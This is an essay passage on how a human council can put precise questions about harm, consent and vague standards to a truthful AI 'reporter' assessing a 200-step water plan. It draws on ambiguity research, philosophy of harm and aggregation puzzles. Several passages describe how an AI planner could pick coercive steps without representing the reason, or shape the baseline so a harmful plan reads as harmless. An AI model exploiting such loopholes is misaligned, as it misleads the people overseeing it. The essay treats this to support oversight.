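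### How often do rulings disagree?

Borderline cases are too common for the council to dismiss. Several research groups have recently measured how often people or language models disagree about whether a rule applies, mostly because AI companies now train models to follow written principles.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from the published constitution of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and reworded each as a requirement on a reply. Five other language models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations tested. That share was above 85% for two rules, one of which required a reply to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

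Unanimity among five judges is hard to reach. If each judge independently departed from the usual ruling only 13% of the time, they would split on about half of all cases. The judges were models, so people might disagree more or less often. Still, the result shows that a rule can sound reasonable without settling most cases.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law, using 5,000 conversations for the final tests. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the rulings, which is zero when all the judges agree.

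The first remedy was to keep the rules unchanged and tell the judges how to read them. The 12 instructions were adapted from principles that courts use, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading a rule broadly in light of its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

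The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the 12 instructions, as if it were 12 different interpreters. Small changes removed nearly all the disagreement. A rule that replies must "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an entropy of 0.413. Rewording it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the entropy to 0.033.

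The rewrite made another rule clearer by demanding less. The original said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version said that it must not "promote or condone" them. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote it, but interpreters could disagree about whether the recipe fails a duty to oppose it. He and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of change can alter the meaning, though most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial shift in the final rewordings. This is the same trade-off as with the 88-hour limit, except that here a model chose the cut-off.

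### Indecision and disagreement

A council whose members split over "adequate" would want to know whether they hold firm but opposing views or can't decide. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a measure called DELTA that distinguishes the two. In the paper, "ambiguity" includes vagueness.

Raters see a policy and a concrete case, and say whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers "yes, it permits it" and "no, it doesn't prohibit it" scores 1. The opposite answers score 0, and a rater who says "no" to both scores 0.5. If x is the average score, the disagreement about that case is

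4x(1 − x)

and a policy's DELTA score is the average over all the cases. If 70% of raters firmly say that the policy permits something and 30% firmly say that it doesn't, the result is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. The formula is twice the chance that two rulings drawn at random will conflict, which in this example is 42%. The doubling makes an even split come out at exactly 1. It also means that scores rise quickly, and a split of 90 to 10 already gives 0.36.

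The score for a case is the sum of two parts. The first is the average of 4x(1 − x) for each rater separately, which is above zero only if some raters are undecided. The second is four times the variance of the raters' scores, which measures how far they differ from one another. Two groups of ten can reach 0.84 in quite different ways:

| The ten raters | Average score | Indecision within raters | Disagreement between raters | Total |
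|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven say "permitted", three say "not permitted" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Four say "permitted", six can't decide | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

If the councillors are like the first group, each could get a clear answer from the reporter by explaining what they mean by "adequate", and the council would then have to decide whose meaning to use. If they are like the second group, most of them have no settled meaning to explain. Earlier research that Dong and colleagues describe suggests giving more context when individuals are uncertain, and discussion when people disagree with each other.

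To test the measure on people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to wording based on the legal test for incitement. They paired these policies with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, drawn equally from Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers then had a language model play 30 imaginary stakeholders and judge the same cases. The ranking of policies by simulated disagreement correlated with the ranking by human disagreement at 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. This moderate result comes from a single subject area, so simulated raters may help a council find troublesome wording but can't replace asking people.

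Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. The researchers designed a separate set of policies to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, and direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. A question that sounds decisive can therefore leave many cases open, and the council is more likely to notice this by trying the question on a few dozen concrete cases than by rereading it.

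Councillors who disagree may also be tempted to settle on vague wording that each can read in their own way. Dong and colleagues expected vague statements to win wider support for this reason, but found no reliable link in records of online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. They used simulated raters to score the statements. In another set of discussions, in Britain, people were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, and opponents were not persuaded by them.

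### Several vague standards at once

The council will probably have more than one standard, so it also matters how the reporter combines them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave language models lists of principles and had them predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. In one procedure, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, it judged the answers by each principle separately, and the majority decided. Given the same principles, the two procedures chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Improving the principles raised this to 78.4%.

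That gap arises because the list has no rule for cases where brevity favours one answer and accuracy the other. A separate comparison in the same study bears more directly on vagueness. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which answer it favoured 72 to 73% of the time. When a single model judged the same principle twice, its judgements matched 80.5% of the time. The inconsistency within one model was therefore about 70% as large as the disagreement between models. Some of that inconsistency is presumably random error, but it is also what we would expect if many of the cases were borderline.

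### One confident reading

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, March 2026) argues that when a term has several legitimate readings, language models tend to settle on one and present the result as *the* answer. Someone who asks a question only once doesn't see the other readings. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. If a librarian or a court had decided what counts as a depiction, others would have known who made the decision and could have challenged the reasons for it.

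One loss that Gur-Arieh and colleagues list is that borderline cases disappear, because a model that has to attach a label gives doubtful cases the same label as clear ones. Another is that the model's standards replace the user's without anyone noticing. They accept that models must often pick one reading to be useful at all. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

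Truthfulness only partly protects the council. A truthful reporter would not describe a borderline supply as clearly adequate if it could give another reply. But if the council permits only "yes" and "no", its own rule forces the reporter to choose one, and the reporter's reading of "adequate" decides the vote. Allowing a third reply would prevent some of this. The councillors could also ask about the same supply under two or three definitions of "adequate". If the answer changes, the decision depends on the definition, and they can debate that openly.

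"Adequate" is fairly easy to apply, because the council can at least count the hours. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "harmful" as an example of a word that is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if we specify emotional harm, we still have to decide how much distress counts.

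## Asking about harm and consent

Suppose the councillors have settled what kinds of loss count as harm and how large a loss has to be to qualify. They ask whether the plan will harm the farming family who sell their land in year six. The family earns $60,000 a year today. The new water prices would cut that to $20,000, and after selling the farm they will live on $35,000. The whole plan leaves them $25,000 a year worse off than the present water system would. But step 112, the purchase, leaves them $15,000 a year better off than if the city brought in the new prices but didn't buy the farm.

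Even with all of this information, the reporter can't answer "yes" or "no" until the council chooses a *baseline*, the situation with which to compare the outcome.

### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states it as the view that an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen, meaning the world most like ours in other respects. The account explains, for example, why painless killing is harmful, since the victim would otherwise have had more of a life.

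Comparing people with how they were before is simpler, but it can miss harms that prevent or delay an improvement. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, yet she has plainly harmed him. The water plan could do similar harm by moving a street from year two to year nine in the pipe-replacement schedule. The lead in the tap water there would be no worse than before, but it would last seven years longer.

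Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* keeps the comparison with the past but adds a second kind of harm, the presence of something bad in itself. The boy's symptoms would presumably count as this second kind.

### Failing to help

In his 2012 paper "Doing Away with Harm", the philosopher Ben Bradley raises two objections to the counterfactual account. The first is about omissions. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because failing to benefit people is not the same as harming them. If it were, a city that considered giving every farm a free well and then dropped the idea would have harmed every farmer.

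Hanna replies that the account covers only benefits that someone would otherwise have received. If Batman was never likely to give Robin the Batmobile, he doesn't harm Robin by deciding to keep it. Hanna accepts that Batman does a little harm in the case of the golf clubs. The Joker surely harms Robin by preventing the gift, and he prevents it only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna suspects that we resist this conclusion because we tend to call an act harmful only when we also think it wrong. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also called *Harm*, argues that this defence fails because we rely on assumptions about well-being that the counterfactual account leaves out.

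Another solution is to let the baseline depend on what people are entitled to expect. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that someone who owes Bob nothing doesn't harm him by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop assistant does harm him by refusing to hand over clubs he has paid for. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the same point with a waiter who is harmed by getting no tip in the United States, where he counts on tips, but not in much of Europe, where he has no reason to expect one.

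For the street that has to wait until year nine, the answer would then depend on whether the city had promised to replace the street's pipes sooner. The reporter can look up a written promise. If there is none and residents disagree about what the city owes them, the council has to decide.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

Bradley's other objection is about *preemption*, where one cause of a loss acts before another that would have had the same effect. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack didn't harm him. Similarly, if a property developer would have driven the farming family out a month after the city did, then on this account the plan harms them only by depriving them of a month on the farm.

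Hanna answers by distinguishing harm in some respect from harm overall, as *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* had done. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, by cutting into the body, but benefits the patient overall. The heart attack harmed Batman in some respects, though probably not overall. The council could ask about both kinds of harm.

This reply is less convincing when the same person is responsible for both the harm and the worse alternative. In an example Bradley takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, an angry man called Knight chokes Phil. Knight has been to anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil instead. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefits Phil. Hanna therefore proposes a different comparison for free acts. Knight's basic intention was to hurt Phil, so we should compare the choking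 with what would have happened if Knight had not tried to hurt him.

An AI's plan can raise the same problem. If the AI already runs the waterworks, what would happen without the plan depends partly on what the AI would do instead. If it would let the pumps decay, even a bad plan could leave everyone better off than having no plan, and the reporter would truthfully answer that the plan harms nobody. The council can prevent this by stating its own baseline, such as "the city goes on running the water system as well as it did last year".

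### Should we give up the word?

Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should replace it with concepts that cause fewer problems. Bradley thought the word deserved to "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning.

Johansson and Risberg think this is premature. They propose that to harm people is to affect their well-being adversely. This fits a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The spray clearly seems to have affected Batman adversely, whatever the Joker would have done instead. Johansson and Risberg don't define "adversely affect", because they think we understand it well enough. That may be a good defence of the concept, but the council would still have to leave the choice of baseline to the reporter.

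Norcross takes a view closer to Bradley's. According to Hanna's summary, Norcross holds that an act harms someone only in comparison with some alternative, that the conversation determines which alternative is relevant, and that harm therefore can't play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that we can call some acts harmful without naming an alternative.

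The council doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if harm has no deep role in ethics, the councillors can ask who will lose what, compared with which alternative. This is close to what Bradley recommended, and it takes only a few more words.

### Two definitions in symbols

Two research groups have defined harm mathematically, partly so that AI systems can take it into account. Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual account and compare what someone did with a *default action*. If the possible outcomes form a list, the harm is

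h = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U a measure of how well off the person is. The default action is ā, and y′ is an outcome it might have had for the same person. P is the probability of y′, given what actually happened, and Σ means we add up the results for every possible y′. The harm is how much better off the person would have been, on average, under the default action, counting any case where they would have been worse off as zero.

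Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, written d, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. Suppose someone does x and the outcome is o. This harms a person if there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that

- u(o) < d, and
- doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

In words, the person ends up below the default level, and the choice of x over some alternative caused the worse outcome. To test for causes, we may hold some facts fixed as they really were. In the Batman example, the cannonball did not in fact kill him. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a formula for the amount of harm, which is the largest value, over all the alternatives, of

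max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

We can apply both definitions to the farm example, measuring well-being by the family's income in thousands of dollars. Suppose the city could also have paid more for the land, which would have left the family with an income of 50.

| Question | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole plan harm the family? | Default action: keep today's system. Harm: 60 − 35 = 25 | Default utility: 60. Harm: 60 − 35 = 25 |
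| Does step 112 harm them, once the new prices are in force? | Default action: don't buy the farm. Harm: 0, because they would have had only 20 | Default utility: 60. Harm: 50 − 35 = 15, because the city could have paid more |
| Does the whole plan harm them, if 30 is all they can reasonably expect? | Default action: keep today's system. Harm: 25 | Default utility: 30. Harm: 0, because 35 is above 30 |

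The two definitions agree about the whole plan when the default utility is what the family earns today. They differ over step 112 because Richens and colleagues compare it with a single default action, while Beckers and colleagues compare it with every option in the model. If the council chose "pay more" as the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition would also give 15.

The options we include can therefore matter a great deal. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer says that the car could only hit the fence or the other car, in which case it harmed Bob but spared him a worse injury. Bob says that it could also have alerted him, and that he would have avoided both. Beckers and colleagues call an act *strictly* harmful if the alternative would have turned out no worse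 for the victim. Bob and the manufacturer agree about everything that happened, but the car strictly harmed him only by Bob's account.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors would prefer Treatment 1.

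If the default action is "no treatment", Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because every patient who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills a fifth of patients and half of those would have recovered without treatment.

Beckers and colleagues also find that Treatment 2 is more harmful, but by a much smaller margin. They treat being cured as the default and calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The figure for Treatment 1 is 16% because 20% of patients die after it, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. So the true answer to "Does Treatment 1 harm anyone?" is "yes" on their definition and "no" on the other.

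Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half the patients die. Richens and colleagues reply that they claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, not that the default action is harmless. They also say that people usually call a medicine less effective, not harmful, when it works less well than another for some patients.

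They offer their own counterexample to the rival definition. An officer could try to rescue a drowning soldier, but one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. This seems wrong, since nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier.

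Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by letting the person who asks choose which chains of cause and effect to count. If a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief from taking $2, we can ignore the effect on the other thief and say that Bob lost $1. But if someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, we should include the effect on the torturer, because preventing the torture was the reason for the shooting. The two cases have the same causal structure, so no single formula gives the answer most people want in both. Beckers and colleagues worry that this freedom lets people choose whichever chains give the result they prefer.

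The choice of definition can also change what a doctor should prescribe. Richens and colleagues studied the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model based on randomised trials, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day. When they gave heavy extra weight to harm, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

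Average results can hide harm from the council. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain from an action, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so a plan can have a good average while doing a great deal of harm, as long as it does even more good. Nobody can calculate the harm from recovery rates alone, since these are the same for both treatments. The AI's model also has to include what would have happened to the same people otherwise.

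*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful the AI believes its decisions are. The council could instead ask a truthful reporter, once it has specified the default, the measure of well-being and which chains of cause and effect count.

### People who would not otherwise exist

So far, we have compared how people fare under the plan with how they would have fared without it. Over a long enough time, this comparison becomes impossible. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Ten years of roadworks, house moves and hourly water prices will change when people meet and when they conceive children. After a few generations, almost everyone in the city will be someone who would not have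 existed without the plan.

Derek Parfit drew attention to this difficulty, now known as the *non-identity problem*, and in *Energy policy and the further future* (1983) he discussed policies that use up resources or leave dangers for later generations. Suppose the city's two new pumping stations draw on an underground reserve that will run dry in year 80. The people living there then will have to ration water, but if their lives are still worth living, the plan hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If the council asks whether the plan will harm anyone alive in year 80, the answer on the counterfactual account is "no". A more careful policy would not have helped these people, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, it would very probably have brought a different and better-off group into existence instead.

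The problem can also arise within the ten years. Suppose a couple meet on a roadworks crew in year one, have a child in year two, and give the child tap water with high levels of lead in year four, after the city changes the disinfectant. The child would not exist without the plan, so on the counterfactual account the *whole plan* has not harmed the child. But the child was already alive when the city took step 41, and would have been healthier if the city had skipped it. A question about step 41 would therefore reveal a harm that a question about the whole plan would not.

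One kind of solution, which Gardner (2014) calls the harm-based approach, drops the requirement that victims be worse off than they would otherwise have been. We could then say that water shortages harm people even if those people owe their existence to the policy that caused the shortages. Another is to compare the people who will live with whoever would have lived in their place. Parfit (1983) favours principles of this kind. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some ways of judging outcomes without regard to who is worse off lead to the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

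Parfit worried that his argument would make people care less about the distant future. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes him asking whether we should pretend that such policies are against the interests of future people, and admitting that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument". A truthful reporter can't do that, but the council can still get a useful answer by asking whether people in year 80 will have less water than the people who would have lived there under the present system.

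### What the harm question contains

"Does this plan harm anyone?" therefore contains at least these questions:

| Precise question | True answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Will the family be worse off than if the city had kept the present system? | Yes, by $25,000 a year |
| Once the new prices are in force, will the sale leave them worse off than keeping the farm? | No, it will leave them $15,000 a year better off |
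| Will they be worse off than if the city had paid more? | Yes, by $15,000 a year |
| Will their income fall below $30,000? | No |
| Will the city break a promise to them? | No, unless it promised them cheap irrigation |
| Will anyone alive in year 80 be worse off than that same person would have been otherwise? | Almost certainly not |
| Will people in year 80 have less water than whoever would have lived there otherwise? | Yes |

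Each of these is a reasonable reading of the original question, so the council could get a true answer of either "yes" or "no" about the same sale.

### What makes consent valid

If the plan will make somebody worse off, the council may next ask whether that person agreed to it. We let surgeons cut open patients who consent, and most of us accept that someone may choose to sell a farm at a loss.

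The usual conditions for valid consent come mainly from medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, sets out the standard list. Somebody must tell the person what they need to know (*disclosure*), and the person must understand it (*understanding*). Nobody else may control the decision by force, threats or manipulation (*voluntariness*), and the person must be capable of making that kind of decision (*competence*). The person must then agree.

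These conditions were designed for one patient deciding about one treatment. The water plan involves thousands of residents and 200 steps, and it changes the circumstances in which some of them decide.

### Consent to a summary

The form that residents sign for the hourly meters in step 57 can't describe every consequence of the plan, so whether the city disclosed enough depends on which standard applies. Medical law has used at least two standards. One requires doctors to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, and the other requires them to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. A form that mentions leaks and prices might meet the first standard, but it would fail the second if it left out that hourly readings show when a home is empty.

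The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that people consent to something *under a description*. A resident who agrees to "a meter that records water use" has not agreed to "a record of when I am out", even though the same device records both. If the reporter counts a signature as consent to everything that fits the form's summary, it can truthfully answer that residents consented to things they never imagined.

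### Consent to the steps but not to the result

Suppose a resident signs the form in year three because she wants the city to find leaks. In year five she supports the new prices because she thinks heavy users should pay more. She then learns that the city charges her most between six and seven in the evening, when she bathes her children. The city needed both the meter and the new prices to charge her more at that hour.

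She agreed to both steps, but nobody asked her about their result. Agreeing to each step doesn't mean she agreed to the two together, just as accepting two dinner invitations doesn't mean agreeing to eat two dinners in one evening. It is reasonable to expect her to work out the result herself when two steps have an obvious connection, but not when there are 200 steps and the council can't work it out either.

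### Consent that the plan has shaped

When the family sells the farm, they are competent adults who know the price and understand the contract, and nobody threatens them. But they agree only because the city set new water prices that made the farm unprofitable.

In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. The city's proposal is an offer if the baseline is the year after the prices rose, because it improves the family's situation. If the baseline is the years before the plan, the city has taken away the family's living and then offered them part of it back. Whether the family's consent is voluntary therefore also depends on the baseline, and the answer is opposite for these two.

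It would be safer to ask whether the family would have sold at this price if the irrigation charges had stayed the same than to ask whether the city raised the charges *in order to* get the land. The question about purpose would work if a person had planned both steps. But a search like the SmartVault's may pick high irrigation charges because they make the land cheaper, without representing that reason anywhere, so the reporter might truthfully say that the planner had no such purpose.

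The plan could also change what people want. If it includes a publicity campaign about the benefits of meters, most residents may approve of them by year ten, partly because of the campaign. The true answer to "Will residents be happy with the result?" would then be "yes". The council can also ask whether today's residents would agree if they knew what the result would be, but a "no" could be misleading, since people often come to like a good change they first opposed. If the two answers differ, the council should at least find out whether new facts or persuasion changed people's minds.

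### Consent by majority

If 70% of residents vote for the plan, the city as a body has agreed to it, but 30% of its residents have refused. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who join a political community agree to accept the decisions of its majority. David Hume replied that most people never chose to join. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave it only by jumping into the sea.

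Some steps have no good alternative to a majority vote. The city can't put chlorine in one home's water and chloramine in the next, and it could never switch between them if every resident had a veto. Keeping the present system wouldn't have everyone's consent either. The case for a majority vote is much weaker for the meters, because the city could leave them out of homes that refuse, and weaker still for the farm, where one family bears a large loss that the voters don't share. The council should ask separately about steps that must apply to everyone and steps that people could refuse.

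### People who cannot be asked

Nobody can get consent from people who don't exist yet, so the answer to "Did everyone affected consent?" is "no" for any plan whose consequences last long enough, including a plan to leave everything as it is. The council then learns nothing about this particular plan from the answer.

We could ask instead whether future people *would* consent, but the non-identity problem makes this test too easy to pass. People who ration water in year 80 might be glad that the city adopted the plan, since otherwise they would not be alive. A more useful test is whether someone who didn't know which generation they would belong to would accept the plan. The reporter could then describe how each generation would fare, though the council would still have to decide how much risk such a person would accept.

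### What the consent question contains

Suppose 90% of households sign the meter form. The form contains what water companies usually disclose, but most residents would have refused to sign if they had known that the readings show when a home is empty. Households that don't sign pay $20 a month more than the standard bill, and the city installs meters in their homes too.

| Precise question | True answer |
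|---|---|
| Did most households sign? | Yes |
| Did every household that got a meter sign? | No |
| Did the form contain what water companies usually disclose? | Yes |
| Did it contain everything that would have changed most residents' minds? | No |
| Did residents agree to a meter? | Most did |
| Did they agree to a record of when they are out? | No |
| Could a household refuse and still pay the same bill as today? | No |
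| Would most households have signed without the $20 increase? | The reporter would have to say |

A reporter could defend answering either "yes" to "Did the residents consent?" by pointing to the signatures and the usual standard of disclosure, or "no" by pointing to the missing information and the extra charge.

The council can write the precise questions once and ask the reporter for which steps these distinctions change the answer. As with the definitions of "adequate", it needs to debate the distinctions only for those steps.

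## Steps that are acceptable alone and harmful together

The council could ask the reporter its precise questions about harm and consent for each of the 200 steps, get an acceptable answer every time, and still approve a plan that does serious harm. This can happen through *accumulation*, where each step does a little of the harm, but too little to change the answer about that step. It can also happen through *interaction*, where the harm comes only from combining two or more steps.

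### Small amounts that add up

A different plan has 200 steps, each of which puts 0.9 units of a pollutant into a river that can safely carry 100. The council asks about each step, "Will this step alone add more than 1 unit?" and hears "no" 200 times, but together the steps add 180 units.

Every answer is true, but each "no" covers any amount from 0 to 1, so the council would have heard the same 200 answers if the total had been zero. With a stricter cut-off of 0.5 units, 200 "no" answers would guarantee a total of at most 100. But the council would then reject a plan in which one step adds 50 units and the others add nothing, even though its total is only half the limit. The council could more simply ask whether the whole plan will add more than 100 units, or ask how much each step adds and sum the replies.

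Risks add up in a similar way. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A council that asked whether any step had more than a 1% chance would again hear only "no". If all 200 risks come from the same hidden weakness, the overall chance could be as low as 0.1%. It can't exceed 20%, the sum of the separate chances, unless the steps make one another more dangerous.

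### The harmless torturers

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about harm that many small acts cause together. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) returns to an imaginary case from an earlier book. In the "bad old days", each torturer turned a switch many times and caused one victim severe pain, although no single turn made a noticeable difference. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

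In the book, Parfit suggested that we should judge some acts as a set. On this view, each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* sets out the opposite view, that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only that particular act's effects are relevant. Parfit called this a mistake in the book, but by 1988 he had decided that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do.

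The draft relies instead on another explanation from the book, that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. A torturer who adds such an amount to the pain of each of a great many victims does as much harm as one who concentrates it all on a single victim. Parfit supported this with a story about a torturer's nephew, who presses the button after either other torturers or a flash of lightning turned the machines half-way up. His act affects the victims the same way in both cases, so whether he belongs to a group hardly seems to matter.

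The council has a simpler problem than the torturers because it approves or rejects all 200 steps together and doesn't have to divide the blame among them. But Parfit's practical advice still applies. He thought that people give too little weight to tiny effects on large numbers of people, and recommended imagining that all the small effects of an act fall on one person. A yes/no question with a cut-off leads to the same mistake, because any amount below the cut-off gets the same answer as zero.

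### Looking for the step that makes the difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends judging acts one at a time, but by the chance that each act triggers the harm. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers don't affect the next order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a total that triggers another crate. Buying one chicken is therefore expected to make one more chicken suffer. In general, if n acts together do harm B, and each is equally likely to trigger it, each has an expected harm of B/n. If the total harm is greater than the total benefit, each act's expected harm is also greater than its expected benefit.

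Pain is a harder case if no single act makes a felt difference. Kagan argues that this can't be true of every act in the series. Suppose a torture machine has 1,000 switches, and the victim answers "no" to "Are you in pain?" when all are off and "yes" when all are on. If no switch ever changed how he felt, he would still answer "no" at the end. So his answer must change at some switch, perhaps only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. Gunnemyr objects that the thresholds in such a series need not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing an imperceptible threshold may do no relevant harm.

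A truthful reporter creates a different difficulty for the argument, which depends on people not knowing what everyone else will do. Kagan accepts that if a customer knew for certain that exactly 66 other chickens would be sold that day, buying a 67th would not change the butcher's order. The council can be just as certain about its river. Leaving out any one step lowers the total from 180 units to 179.1, so no single step determines whether the river is safe. The city would have to drop 89 steps to get below the limit, and the council can discover this only by considering the steps together.

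### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for going up one setting, but he can never go down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each week he seems to have a good reason to go up. But he will eventually reach settings so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

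Milder versions of this problem are common in everyday life. White (2017) gives the example of a doughnut, which gives definite pleasure today and does no harm worth worrying about, although a habit of eating doughnuts can be harmful. A common solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when the self-torturer gets there, going up one more setting still looks worthwhile.

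Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss another reply, from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. If the self-torturer tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. This difference is evidence that the second hurts slightly more, so he should expect a little extra pain from it and stop when the money no longer makes up for the increase.

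Tenenbaum and Raffman respond with the example of a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The thousandth cigarette involves the same trade-off as the first, so there is no point at which the smoker should start to refuse. They conclude that we need a different account of *vague projects*, which have no definite point at which they are complete. They also deny that the self-torturer's puzzle depends on the sorites paradox, the argument in which one more hour without water never seems to matter. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks their argument for this denial fails.

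The 200 steps that each carry a 0.1% chance of disaster resemble the cigarettes, in that nobody can point to the step at which the plan becomes too risky. But a council could still judge each step correctly by using exact figures, and would go wrong only if it counted 0.1% as zero. If a disaster would cost $2 billion, a 0.1% chance of it costs $2 million on average, so a step that brings in $1 million is not worth taking, whether it comes first or last.

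If the council approved the plan one step at a time and compared each step only with the one before, it would be in the self-torturer's position at every vote. Voting on the whole plan lets it compare the end with the beginning.

### Harm that no step does alone

Measuring the exact harm of each step alone doesn't reveal the harm they do together, because the figure for every step is zero. In the water plan, ending the use of the anti-corrosion chemical (step 36) is harmless as long as the water is high in chlorine, and replacing the chlorine with chloramine (step 41) is harmless as long as the city keeps adding the chemical. Taking both steps removes both protections, and lead gets into the water.

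The plan has at least two more pairs of steps like this. The city can charge a resident more for her children's bath time only if it has both the hourly meters and the new prices. The farming family agree to the sale only because the new prices came first.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) formally proves that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "these capabilities together produce that one". The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

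The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

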